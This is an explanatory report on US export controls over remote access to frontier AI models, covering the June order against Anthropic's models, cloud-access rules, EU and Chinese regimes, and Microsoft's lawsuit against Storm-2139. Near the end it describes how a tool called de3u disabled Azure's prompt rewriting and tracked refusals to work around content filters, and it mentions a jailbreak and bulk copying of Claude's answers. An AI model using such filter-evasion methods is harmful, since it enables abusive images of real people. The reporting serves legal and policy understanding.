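Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, because asking a model to fix code takes no special skill. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific points to test in the June dispute, though it would not have settled the dispute by itself, because they disagreed about the facts.

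### Why Anthropic could not sort users by nationality

A provider can block a country if it knows roughly where its users are. The June order also depended on each user's legal status. Under US export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States.

A French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco therefore counted as a foreign person, even though her network address and bank card were American, while a French colleague with permanent residence did not. The order also covered every destination abroad, so an American visiting Paris could not use the models either.

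Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Asking for identity documents would not have solved the problem that evening, because a driving licence may not show nationality and a foreign passport does not show whether its holder has permanent residence in the United States.

Business customers' users were even harder to screen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that foreign employees and contractors can reach a model through internal tools, automated agents and other software without logging in to it. Suppose a New York bank has built Fable into a program that 5,000 of its staff use. Anthropic sees requests from the bank's API key, and only the bank knows which employees are foreign. Anthropic would have had to ask every such customer to check its staff, block some of them and vouch for the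 result.

The exemption of 26 June avoided this problem by naming organisations and covering their foreign employees. Anthropic could then ignore a user's nationality and check which organisation held the account, which it already knew how to do.

### What US law counts as an export

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sending or taking a controlled item out of the United States is an export, and this includes sending files over the internet. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, an American company that shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in Texas has exported it to India under the EAR.

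Companies usually learn what they may export from public rules and lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can also send a single company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for the transactions it names. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the method familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

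Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technology that is essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users, or serve military intelligence purposes, in certain countries. These include China and Russia.

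Neither ground is enough unless the EAR cover the model. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify an item for which Fable or Mythos was required. Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit the definition best. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

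Controlling the weights would not have affected ordinary foreign customers, who never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's own foreign engineers. To stop foreign customers from using the model, the government had to treat that use as an export or a release.

### The case against treating access as an export

BIS had told companies the opposite for years. In 2009 it advised that supplying computing power through the cloud is a service outside the EAR. A company later asked whether the same applied to online stores where customers run a program on the provider's servers without downloading it (BIS, 2014). According to the lawyer DeButts (2014), BIS answered that letting someone use controlled software only in the cloud does not export the software to that person.

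Mayer Brown cites these two opinions and one from 2011 as a consistent policy that companies have relied on. The 2011 opinion is less relevant because it concerned a cloud provider's foreign technical staff, not its customers. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) also warned that the first two opinions covered only a limited range of situations. The 2014 opinion is therefore the main support for this policy. It closely matches an API, and BIS still had it on its website in 2026.

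The wording of the regulations supports the same conclusion. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, so neither a brief look at an item nor the mere possibility of access is necessarily enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this to Claude. The essay says it is "a considerable stretch" to treat a customer reading an answer as a release of the model, because the customer never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

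Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would give BIS power over remote access, and it would seem unnecessary if BIS already had that power. This is weaker evidence than the 2014 opinion, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The mismatch between the order's reach and its legal basis is more serious. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in specified countries, but Lutnick used it to require licences for Canada, Britain and everywhere else. He also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him on 18 June for the factual basis, and whether the department had consulted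 and given public notice as section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. If it had not, the order's other legal ground would be weak too.

Harvard Law Review adds that the EAR exempt software that is already widely available, which might include Fable. That argument seems weaker because, although many people could use Fable, Anthropic never published it and customers had no copy to pass on.

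### The government's best reply

According to Mayer Brown, the letter is based on the assumption that BIS can regulate remote access. Commentators have therefore had to work out how the government might defend that assumption.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected to the 2014 opinion, arguing that downloading makes no practical difference because someone who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were on their own computer. If export controls exist to keep abilities from adversaries, where the program runs should not matter. One important difference remains, because a provider can cut off a remote user but cannot take back a download.

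The government could also argue that Claude's answers give away part of the model, because a rival can train on them. Harvard Law Review counters this argument with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same logic, the possibility of copying a model should not make every use of it a release.

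The copying campaigns weaken that comparison somewhat, because Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude show that the risk is real. The campaigns would be a good reason to control bulk collection of answers, but they are not a reason to treat a Canadian programmer who asks Fable to correct one function as having received the model.

The most promising argument, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that Fable's answer could itself be an export if it gives controlled technology to a user abroad. The EAR already cover some tools for attacking computers, and information needed to develop or use those tools may count as controlled technology. On this argument, the government would not need to show that the user had received any part of the model.

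But Lutnick's order covered the models, not particular answers, and most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify a complete ban this way, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. The legal dispute therefore depends on the factual dispute about Amazon's jailbreak. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case in that factual dispute, because weaker models that nobody restricted could do the same things.

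The government can reasonably defend the order's worldwide reach, because a licence requirement for China alone would have missed Chinese users whose resellers held accounts in other countries. The GTG-1002 campaign had also shown that foreign spies would use Claude. However, resellers can also use American servers, as the covert biology platform did. A rule about foreigners would have stopped that platform only if Anthropic could identify the people behind the accounts.

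If the government is right that remote use can be an export, BIS could also require licences for non-AI cloud software with foreign users, such as programs that look for security flaws. Mayer Brown therefore also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS meant to control only these models' ability to help with attacks. BIS could give this narrower control a firmer basis by publishing technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

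Treasury sanctions are another possibility, since the sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law that authorizes them protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

A judge nearly heard these arguments. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American but employs Canadian developers in Canada, and its product depended on Anthropic's models. The company said in its complaint that losing them caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

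Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

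Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. The case ended without a ruling on the government's authority. If the department issued a similar order, a company would have to file a new suit, and another short order might end before a court could decide.

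### Allies and foreign staff

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and usually had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies' plans for losing a supplier did not cover this situation. Such plans deal with a supplier that breaks down or goes bankrupt, but Anthropic could still provide the service and the law forbade it. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight.

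Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. The order was meant to protect against a weakness in those safeguards, but it shut out one of the teams best placed to find other weaknesses.

For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees also could not use the company's newest models without a licence. Rozenshtein had warned that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. He also thought that it would make foreign experts harder to recruit if it lasted, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would return to China. The controls ended too soon to test either prediction. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had already dropped by 89% since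 2017, according to Stanford University figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski.

They compare the allies' position with the history of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and even after that it could deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. They expect a similar reaction to American control of AI, because allies can never be completely sure that promises of access will be kept.

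That response would be harder to copy with AI, because developers replace their best models within months, whereas a navigation satellite stays useful for years. The cost of training a leading model also grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most countries cannot keep up. They recommend cheaper protection, such as negotiated guarantees of access, local control over the machines that run models, and open-weight models as a reserve.

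Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and relying on them is risky because China could restrict later versions. It could not restrict copies that people had already downloaded, so a hospital or ministry running a slightly older model on its own machines would still have a working model the morning after a restriction, unlike Fable's foreign customers.

### Whether the order was retaliation

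Some observers saw the order as punishment. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep the military from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

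A federal judge later found the Pentagon's measures unlawful, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The ruling makes it more plausible that Lutnick's letter was retaliation, but it concerned a different department's actions and does not show why he wrote it. Cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus told his followers that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising its model as a kind of weapon.

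OpenAI's experience suggests that the government also had a wider policy in mind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June until the government asked for the limited release described earlier. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after its own.

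### The voluntary framework

The executive order of 2 June had set up a less restrictive arrangement than export controls. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), it directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary, and the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed compulsory licensing by executive order alone, because he would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress.

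The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that developers no longer have a real choice. After June, every company knew that the government could take its newest model off the market in an evening, so a request to delay a launch carried an obvious threat. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, worries that officials could favour companies they like or demand changes to what models say. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reached the same conclusion about licensing in June, and Lawfare used the same term in October.

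"Licensing" describes the government's influence well, but it implies that the rules are more settled than they are. A licensing law would normally set criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Developers have no public version of any of these, so the arrangement is less predictable than a licence. It has not visibly stopped new releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, but without the text of the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the government delayed or changed either model.

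Some of the order's critics still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models only days before the letter arrived. Both want Congress to write the rules, with published standards and protection against political favouritism. The Center also wants courts to be able to review each decision.

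Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open-weight models. The framework relies on cooperation from developers, which Washington cannot expect from Moonshot or Alibaba. An American company may therefore hold back a closed model for a month of government testing while a Chinese competitor publishes weights that anyone can download.

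## American, Chinese and European rules on access across borders

The June letters applied to a single company and lasted 18 days. A government that wants a lasting rule for everyone has to decide what the rule applies to, such as the model's weights or the customer's owner. Suppose an employee at the Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in Hangzhou, China, uses a cloud account registered in Singapore to query an American company's closed model. The model's weights and chips are in Frankfurt, Germany, and its answer may be shown to a shopper in Paris. A rule about weights might not cover this request even if a rule about owners would forbid it.

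### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations whose developers had not published the weights. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, with an exception for companies that were headquartered in the United States or 18 close allies and met security conditions.

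Customers who only used a model through an API did not need a licence. Mayer Brown notes that the rule did not specify whether a model, as distinct from its weights, counts as technology.

The rule did affect cloud companies that rent out chips. If a foreign company rented chips in Virginia, trained a powerful model on them and downloaded the weights, the download would be an export. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the cloud company could be guilty of aiding and abetting a violation. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence if one was required.

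Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. Two days earlier, BIS told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, and deleted the control-list entry for model weights at the same time. The government can still argue that weights are controlled technology under the general definition.

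Enforcing the rule would have made little difference to the cases described so far. The copiers, resellers, biologists and hackers all used Claude's answers, and none is known to have taken its weights.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to its banking committee, and it had gone no further by June. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection such as the internet, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*.

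The bill would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department may control. It would not forbid anything by itself, because the department would then have to decide which items, countries and uses need a licence. PolicyRisk's *Remote Access Security Act* describes a companion bill from Senator David McCormick that would require a public report within a year and a meeting with industry about privacy, costs and consistent licensing.

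The bill's reach would depend on what counts as the "item". In the Frankfurt example, the chips are the clearest candidate, because US export rules already list them and apply to them abroad. The model is a less certain candidate now that BIS has deleted the entry for weights. The bill would therefore cover a company renting Nvidia processors more clearly than one buying answers from Claude, unless BIS also listed models.

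### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Since November 2023, licence requirements for advanced chips have depended partly on where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this test still applied, despite its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The Hangzhou company's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy the best American chips. It could still rent them in someone else's data centre, because BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

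The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. These countries include China, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of it.

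The location of a data centre matters less under the rule than where its customers are headquartered, so the rule can apply to a data centre in Norway or Germany. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the rule as restricting exports to data centres in the embargoed countries.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,824:

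`12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips`

The limit is low by the standards of leading laboratories but high enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on chips with the same score. A company renting 758 of those chips could finish the same training in about five months without exceeding the limit.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total includes chips at sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. Two such sites with 400 H100s each for Chinese customers would together exceed the limit, though neither would alone.

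The licence requirement applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of the intended use, which in US export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. It also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips for German carmakers could need a licence if it then signed a large Chinese customer. Operators that already supplied such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

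BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network. It also began requiring licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion to other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need these licences if the supplier reports the transaction.

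The rule mainly concerns renting machines, but it could also affect a data centre that runs a closed model for Chinese-owned customers. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering computing power supplied "to or for" such companies, and running a model for them uses computing power. BIS would have to decide whether that use counts as supplying computing power under the rule.

Even if it did, few API customers would come near the threshold. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, Claude was producing about 69,000 tokens a second, or 92 for each of 758 H100s. Data centres usually get much more than that from each chip by answering many users at once. The comparison is rough because reading long prompts takes extra work. Still, the largest known copying campaign might have stayed below a limit designed to stop companies from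 training models.

### China's draft of October 2026

China's proposal of 16 October 2026 treats API access very differently than the June letters do. It would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the proposal covers deploying a restricted model overseas but does not cover foreigners using one through a website, app or API.

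Under this draft, Alibaba could keep a restricted version of Qwen on servers in Hangzhou and sell answers to customers in Singapore, but it would need permission to install the same model in Frankfurt. BIS has traditionally taken a similar position on cloud software, allowing foreign customers to use a program as long as it stays in its home country.

This arrangement protects the weights while still allowing Chinese developers to sell the service abroad. They may still lose some customers. A German bank, for example, might be unwilling to send its documents to Hangzhou and would consider a Chinese model only if it ran within Europe, but a restricted model could not run there without China's approval.

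The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. China's Commerce Ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Under the exemption, downloaded copies of Kimi K3 would be outside the controls, but a developer might need a licence to publish the weights of a later model. The simpler procedure suggests the ministry expects such releases to continue.

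The list was still a proposal when AsiaOne described it, but ChinaTalk reported in October that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final version takes effect.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, even if the provider is abroad. Regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The measures do not cover a company that uses AI only internally.

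### The EU AI Act and its effect abroad

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, including an American developer with no European office. It also covers foreign providers and business users of an AI system when the system's output is used in the EU.

These tests do not include the server's location, so running a model in Frankfurt for a customer in Singapore does not by itself make the customer subject to the Act. But if the customer uses the model to rank applicants for jobs in Paris, the output is used in the Union and the customer may have duties under European law. Without this provision, a European employer could avoid the Act by sending its recruitment to a contractor abroad.

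The duties apply from different dates:

- **2 February 2025:** bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring
- **2 August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose models, including technical documentation and a summary of the training data
- **2 August 2026:** the European Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines
- **2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028:** duties for high-risk systems, with recruitment tools in the earlier group

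The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk dates, as The National Law Review reported. Developers that had models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act regulates what a system does and how its maker manages the risks. Its rules don't depend on the user's nationality, so a Chinese-owned company in Singapore has the same access under the Act as a German one.

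### One request under every rule

The table shows how each rule applies to an ordinary request from the Singapore office, assuming the office uses the answer in Singapore. For comparison, it also includes two of the measures described earlier.

| Rule and what it attaches to | Who is bound | Is the request allowed? | Who could find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule: weights | The companies that move the weights | Yes, since the weights stay in Frankfurt | The developer and cloud company know where the weights are |
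| June letters: nationality and destination | Anthropic | Not for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 while the controls lasted | Anthropic, if it could tell who was asking |
| Remote Access Security Act: use over a network | Nobody until the bill becomes law and BIS writes rules | Yes | The cloud company would be best placed to check |
| November 2026 rule: chips and the customer's headquarters | Chip suppliers and data centre operators | Yes, at this volume | The operator, by checking who owns the customer |
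| China's draft: deployment of Chinese technology abroad | Exporters of the listed technologies | Yes, because the model is American | China's government has no role in the request |
| EU AI Act: sale or use in the Union | The developer, for models it sells in the EU | Yes | EU officials can question the developer but do not see each request |
| Anthropic's terms: ownership | The customer, by contract | No, if the model is Claude | Anthropic or the cloud company, if either learns who owns the office |

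Under the public rules in force in December 2026, no government in the table forbids the request. Anthropic does because a Chinese company owns more than half of the customer. OpenAI might accept the same office if it can monitor the account. The outcome could therefore depend on which American company runs the model, even though both companies are subject to the same US law.

The ownership tests also differ. If one Chinese company owns 30% of a Singapore venture, another owns 25%, and Singaporean investors own the rest, Anthropic's terms exclude the venture because companies headquartered in China own 55% in total. The November rule's test is whether the venture or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The venture may have no single parent, in which case it could fall outside the rule, but the operator would still have to investigate who controls it.

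A company might also move its real headquarters from Hangzhou to Singapore, which could take it outside the November rule without changing its staff or products. Anthropic's test might still apply to it because of its Chinese shareholders or their control of the business.

Other changes to the example would make different governments' rules relevant. Renting 800 H100s in Frankfurt could require an American licence for the chips. China's draft would be relevant if a restricted Chinese model replaced the American one, and the EU Act would apply if the answers were used to choose employees in Paris.

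### When investigators want the records

Suppose US investigators suspect the Singapore office of copying a model, and the cloud company keeps the office's records in Frankfurt. The CLOUD Act requires an American provider to produce data it controls in response to a valid US warrant or order, even if it stores the data abroad. Congress passed the Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland.

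European data-protection law can conflict with an American court's order to hand over data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The provider may have another lawful reason to transfer the data, but the foreign order does not automatically supply one. A provider could therefore face a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for obeying an American court, or be held in contempt by that court for refusing.

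Personal data can include the names of the office's employees, their network addresses and any information about other people in their prompts. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to protect non-personal data from foreign government access that would conflict with European law. This protection could cover source code or product designs that an employee pastes into a prompt.

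The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask the American court to cancel or narrow a demand if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and if disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a suitable agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. For other countries, the provider has to rely on the court's general willingness to consider foreign law. Prosecutors can also ask the German authorities for help under a legal-assistance treaty, which avoids the conflict but usually takes longer.

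Investigators might also need records from Hangzhou, for example to see whether engineers trained a model on the answers. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. The American cloud company could reveal what the Singapore office asked, but evidence of what the office's Chinese parent did with the answers might remain in China.

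Investigators also cannot use these laws to obtain records that a provider never kept. If the office used zero data retention, an American warrant could obtain its account and payment details but not its conversations. How long providers must keep records could therefore matter more to an investigation than which government may demand them.

### Customer checks for cloud providers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses and information about their real owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

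The department had not made the proposal binding when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that supported the reports on training. He kept a 2021 order that supported the identity checks, so the two parts of the proposal no longer had the same legal basis.

The proposed checks would have covered the Singapore office's cloud account if the office could use it to run its own software on rented machines. They would not clearly have covered a simple API account with a model developer, because the proposal concerned general computing services. The operator of a shadow API could therefore have passed the checks for its own servers without telling Anthropic anything about its customers.

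The November 2026 rule introduced some customer checks to enforce the chip licences. Data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must now check whether people in Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers. These checks cover ownership in more detail than an ordinary identity check would, but the 2024 proposal would also have applied to small foreign customers.

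A cloud company that discovers during these checks that a customer has a Chinese parent company could use the information to enforce Anthropic's terms. But nothing in the rule's summary requires it to tell Anthropic, and privacy law or its contract with the customer may limit what it can share. The data centre operator and the account manager may also be separate companies, in which case one could know who owns the customer while only the other can see suspicious requests.

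### The arguments over remote access

The best argument for controlling rented chips is that they do the same work as purchased ones. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November rule brings controls on remote access closer to the existing limits on physical shipments. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as the end of loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years".

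Chinese companies appear to have relied on this route. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The Business Times also reports that computing restrictions could delay Zhipu's already late GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, until the first quarter of 2027 or later, though that forecast comes from one anonymous source.

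Data centres in Asia are looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to the same newspaper. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but a fall of that size could have other causes, such as new supply.

Rented chips are easier to control than chips a customer owns, because an operator can end a contract, whereas a government may have to find and seize smuggled hardware. A company using hundreds of advanced chips for months is also easier to identify than someone with a stolen API key. The November rule applies to this kind of company, so it is easier to enforce than an order to identify every foreign user of a model.

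Critics can reasonably object that the remote-access rule treats buying and renting chips inconsistently. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows exports of some advanced chips to China if, among other conditions, the recipient has adequate security procedures and an independent tester in the United States checks the chips. A Chinese company might therefore be allowed to own a chip but need a separate licence to use a similar one in Malaysia remotely. Separate treatment makes sense if Washington wants to examine each arrangement, but it weakens the claim that the remote-access rule simply extends an existing ban.

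The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States. It controls the supply of chips to overseas data centres, so a Chinese-owned company could rent the same machines in Virginia without triggering this licence requirement. BIS could use other rules against a dangerous customer, and the Remote Access Security Act could give it a general power to control such access. The government might prefer to leave the gap open, because its investigators can reach an American data centre more easily.

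Operators face legal uncertainty even when they want to comply. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were lawful. Many operators had relied on BIS's previous advice. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), published by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS has narrowed but not entirely abandoned its old position on cloud services. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

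Other countries may also object to enforcing American policy on their territory. BIS says it will consider import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, according to which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading AI systems. The threat of penalties gives smaller states, even those that share Washington's concerns about China, another reason to seek the access guarantees and local control that the two researchers recommend.

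The case for controlling rented chips does not easily extend to API queries. Chinese laboratories need a large, steady supply of computing power to train models, so a volume threshold can separate them from most other customers. But someone seeking help with an attack may need only a few answers, and someone copying a model could spread requests over thousands of accounts to stay below a threshold based on answers, as with Anthropic's per-account limits.

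## Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen Azure access and legal action against copiers

A developer that catches someone misusing its model can sue without waiting for new export rules. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that used stolen API keys to sell access to OpenAI's image models on Azure, its cloud platform. Within weeks, Microsoft had a court order to seize one of the group's websites. A foreign laboratory that trains on a model's answers would be much harder to sue successfully. Members of Congress have instead proposed export controls and sanctions against such laboratories.

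### How the Azure scheme worked

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' keys to make images that its rules prohibit. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a group it calls Storm-2139 collected the keys from public sources. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company conceded that it did not know how the group had obtained all the keys.

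Users of the service ran a program called de3u, which gave them a simple page for describing the image they wanted. De3u sent the description to a relay server, which forwarded it to Azure with a stolen key. The relay then saved the finished image on an Amazon server in Virginia and sent it back to the user.

De3u also tried to stop Azure from rewriting users' descriptions, one of the service's safeguards, and reported which descriptions Azure refused. This helped the group work out how to get past the filters. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

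Microsoft first cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, but the group could resume as soon as it found others.

### The seven claims

Microsoft filed its original complaint on 19 December 2024 against ten people it could not yet name, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The amended complaint, from February 2025, contains seven claims:

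| Legal basis | What Microsoft alleged |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants entered Azure's computers without authorisation and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), ban on circumvention | They used stolen keys to get past the controls on Microsoft's copyrighted software |
| DMCA, ban on trafficking | They supplied other people with tools for doing the same |
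| Lanham Act, on trademarks | They distributed harmful images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) | They ran a criminal enterprise based on fraud |
| Trespass to chattels, under Virginia law | They used Microsoft's computers without permission and burdened them |
| Tortious interference, under Virginia law | They disrupted Microsoft's contracts with customers by draining the customers' accounts |

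The computer-fraud claim looks strong, because people using stolen keys can hardly argue that Microsoft authorized their access. The circumvention claim is less certain, because American courts have disagreed about whether someone who enters another person's valid password "circumvents" a control or merely uses the password without permission. If it succeeds, the DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 acts, which could cost the defendants between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

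### What the Virginia court could reach

Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia should hear a case against people on several continents. It argued that the group had chosen to rely on computers there. One of the group's web addresses ended in .org and another in .net, and the organisations that run those endings are based in Reston, Virginia. The Amazon server that stored the images was also in the state. Microsoft argued that even if these links to Virginia were not enough, the group's dealings with the United States as a whole were sufficient.

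The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft had not yet identified the people it was suing, so these early orders are weak evidence of how the claims would fare against a determined defence. The orders still disrupted the group. After the filings became public in January 2025, some members blamed each other in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

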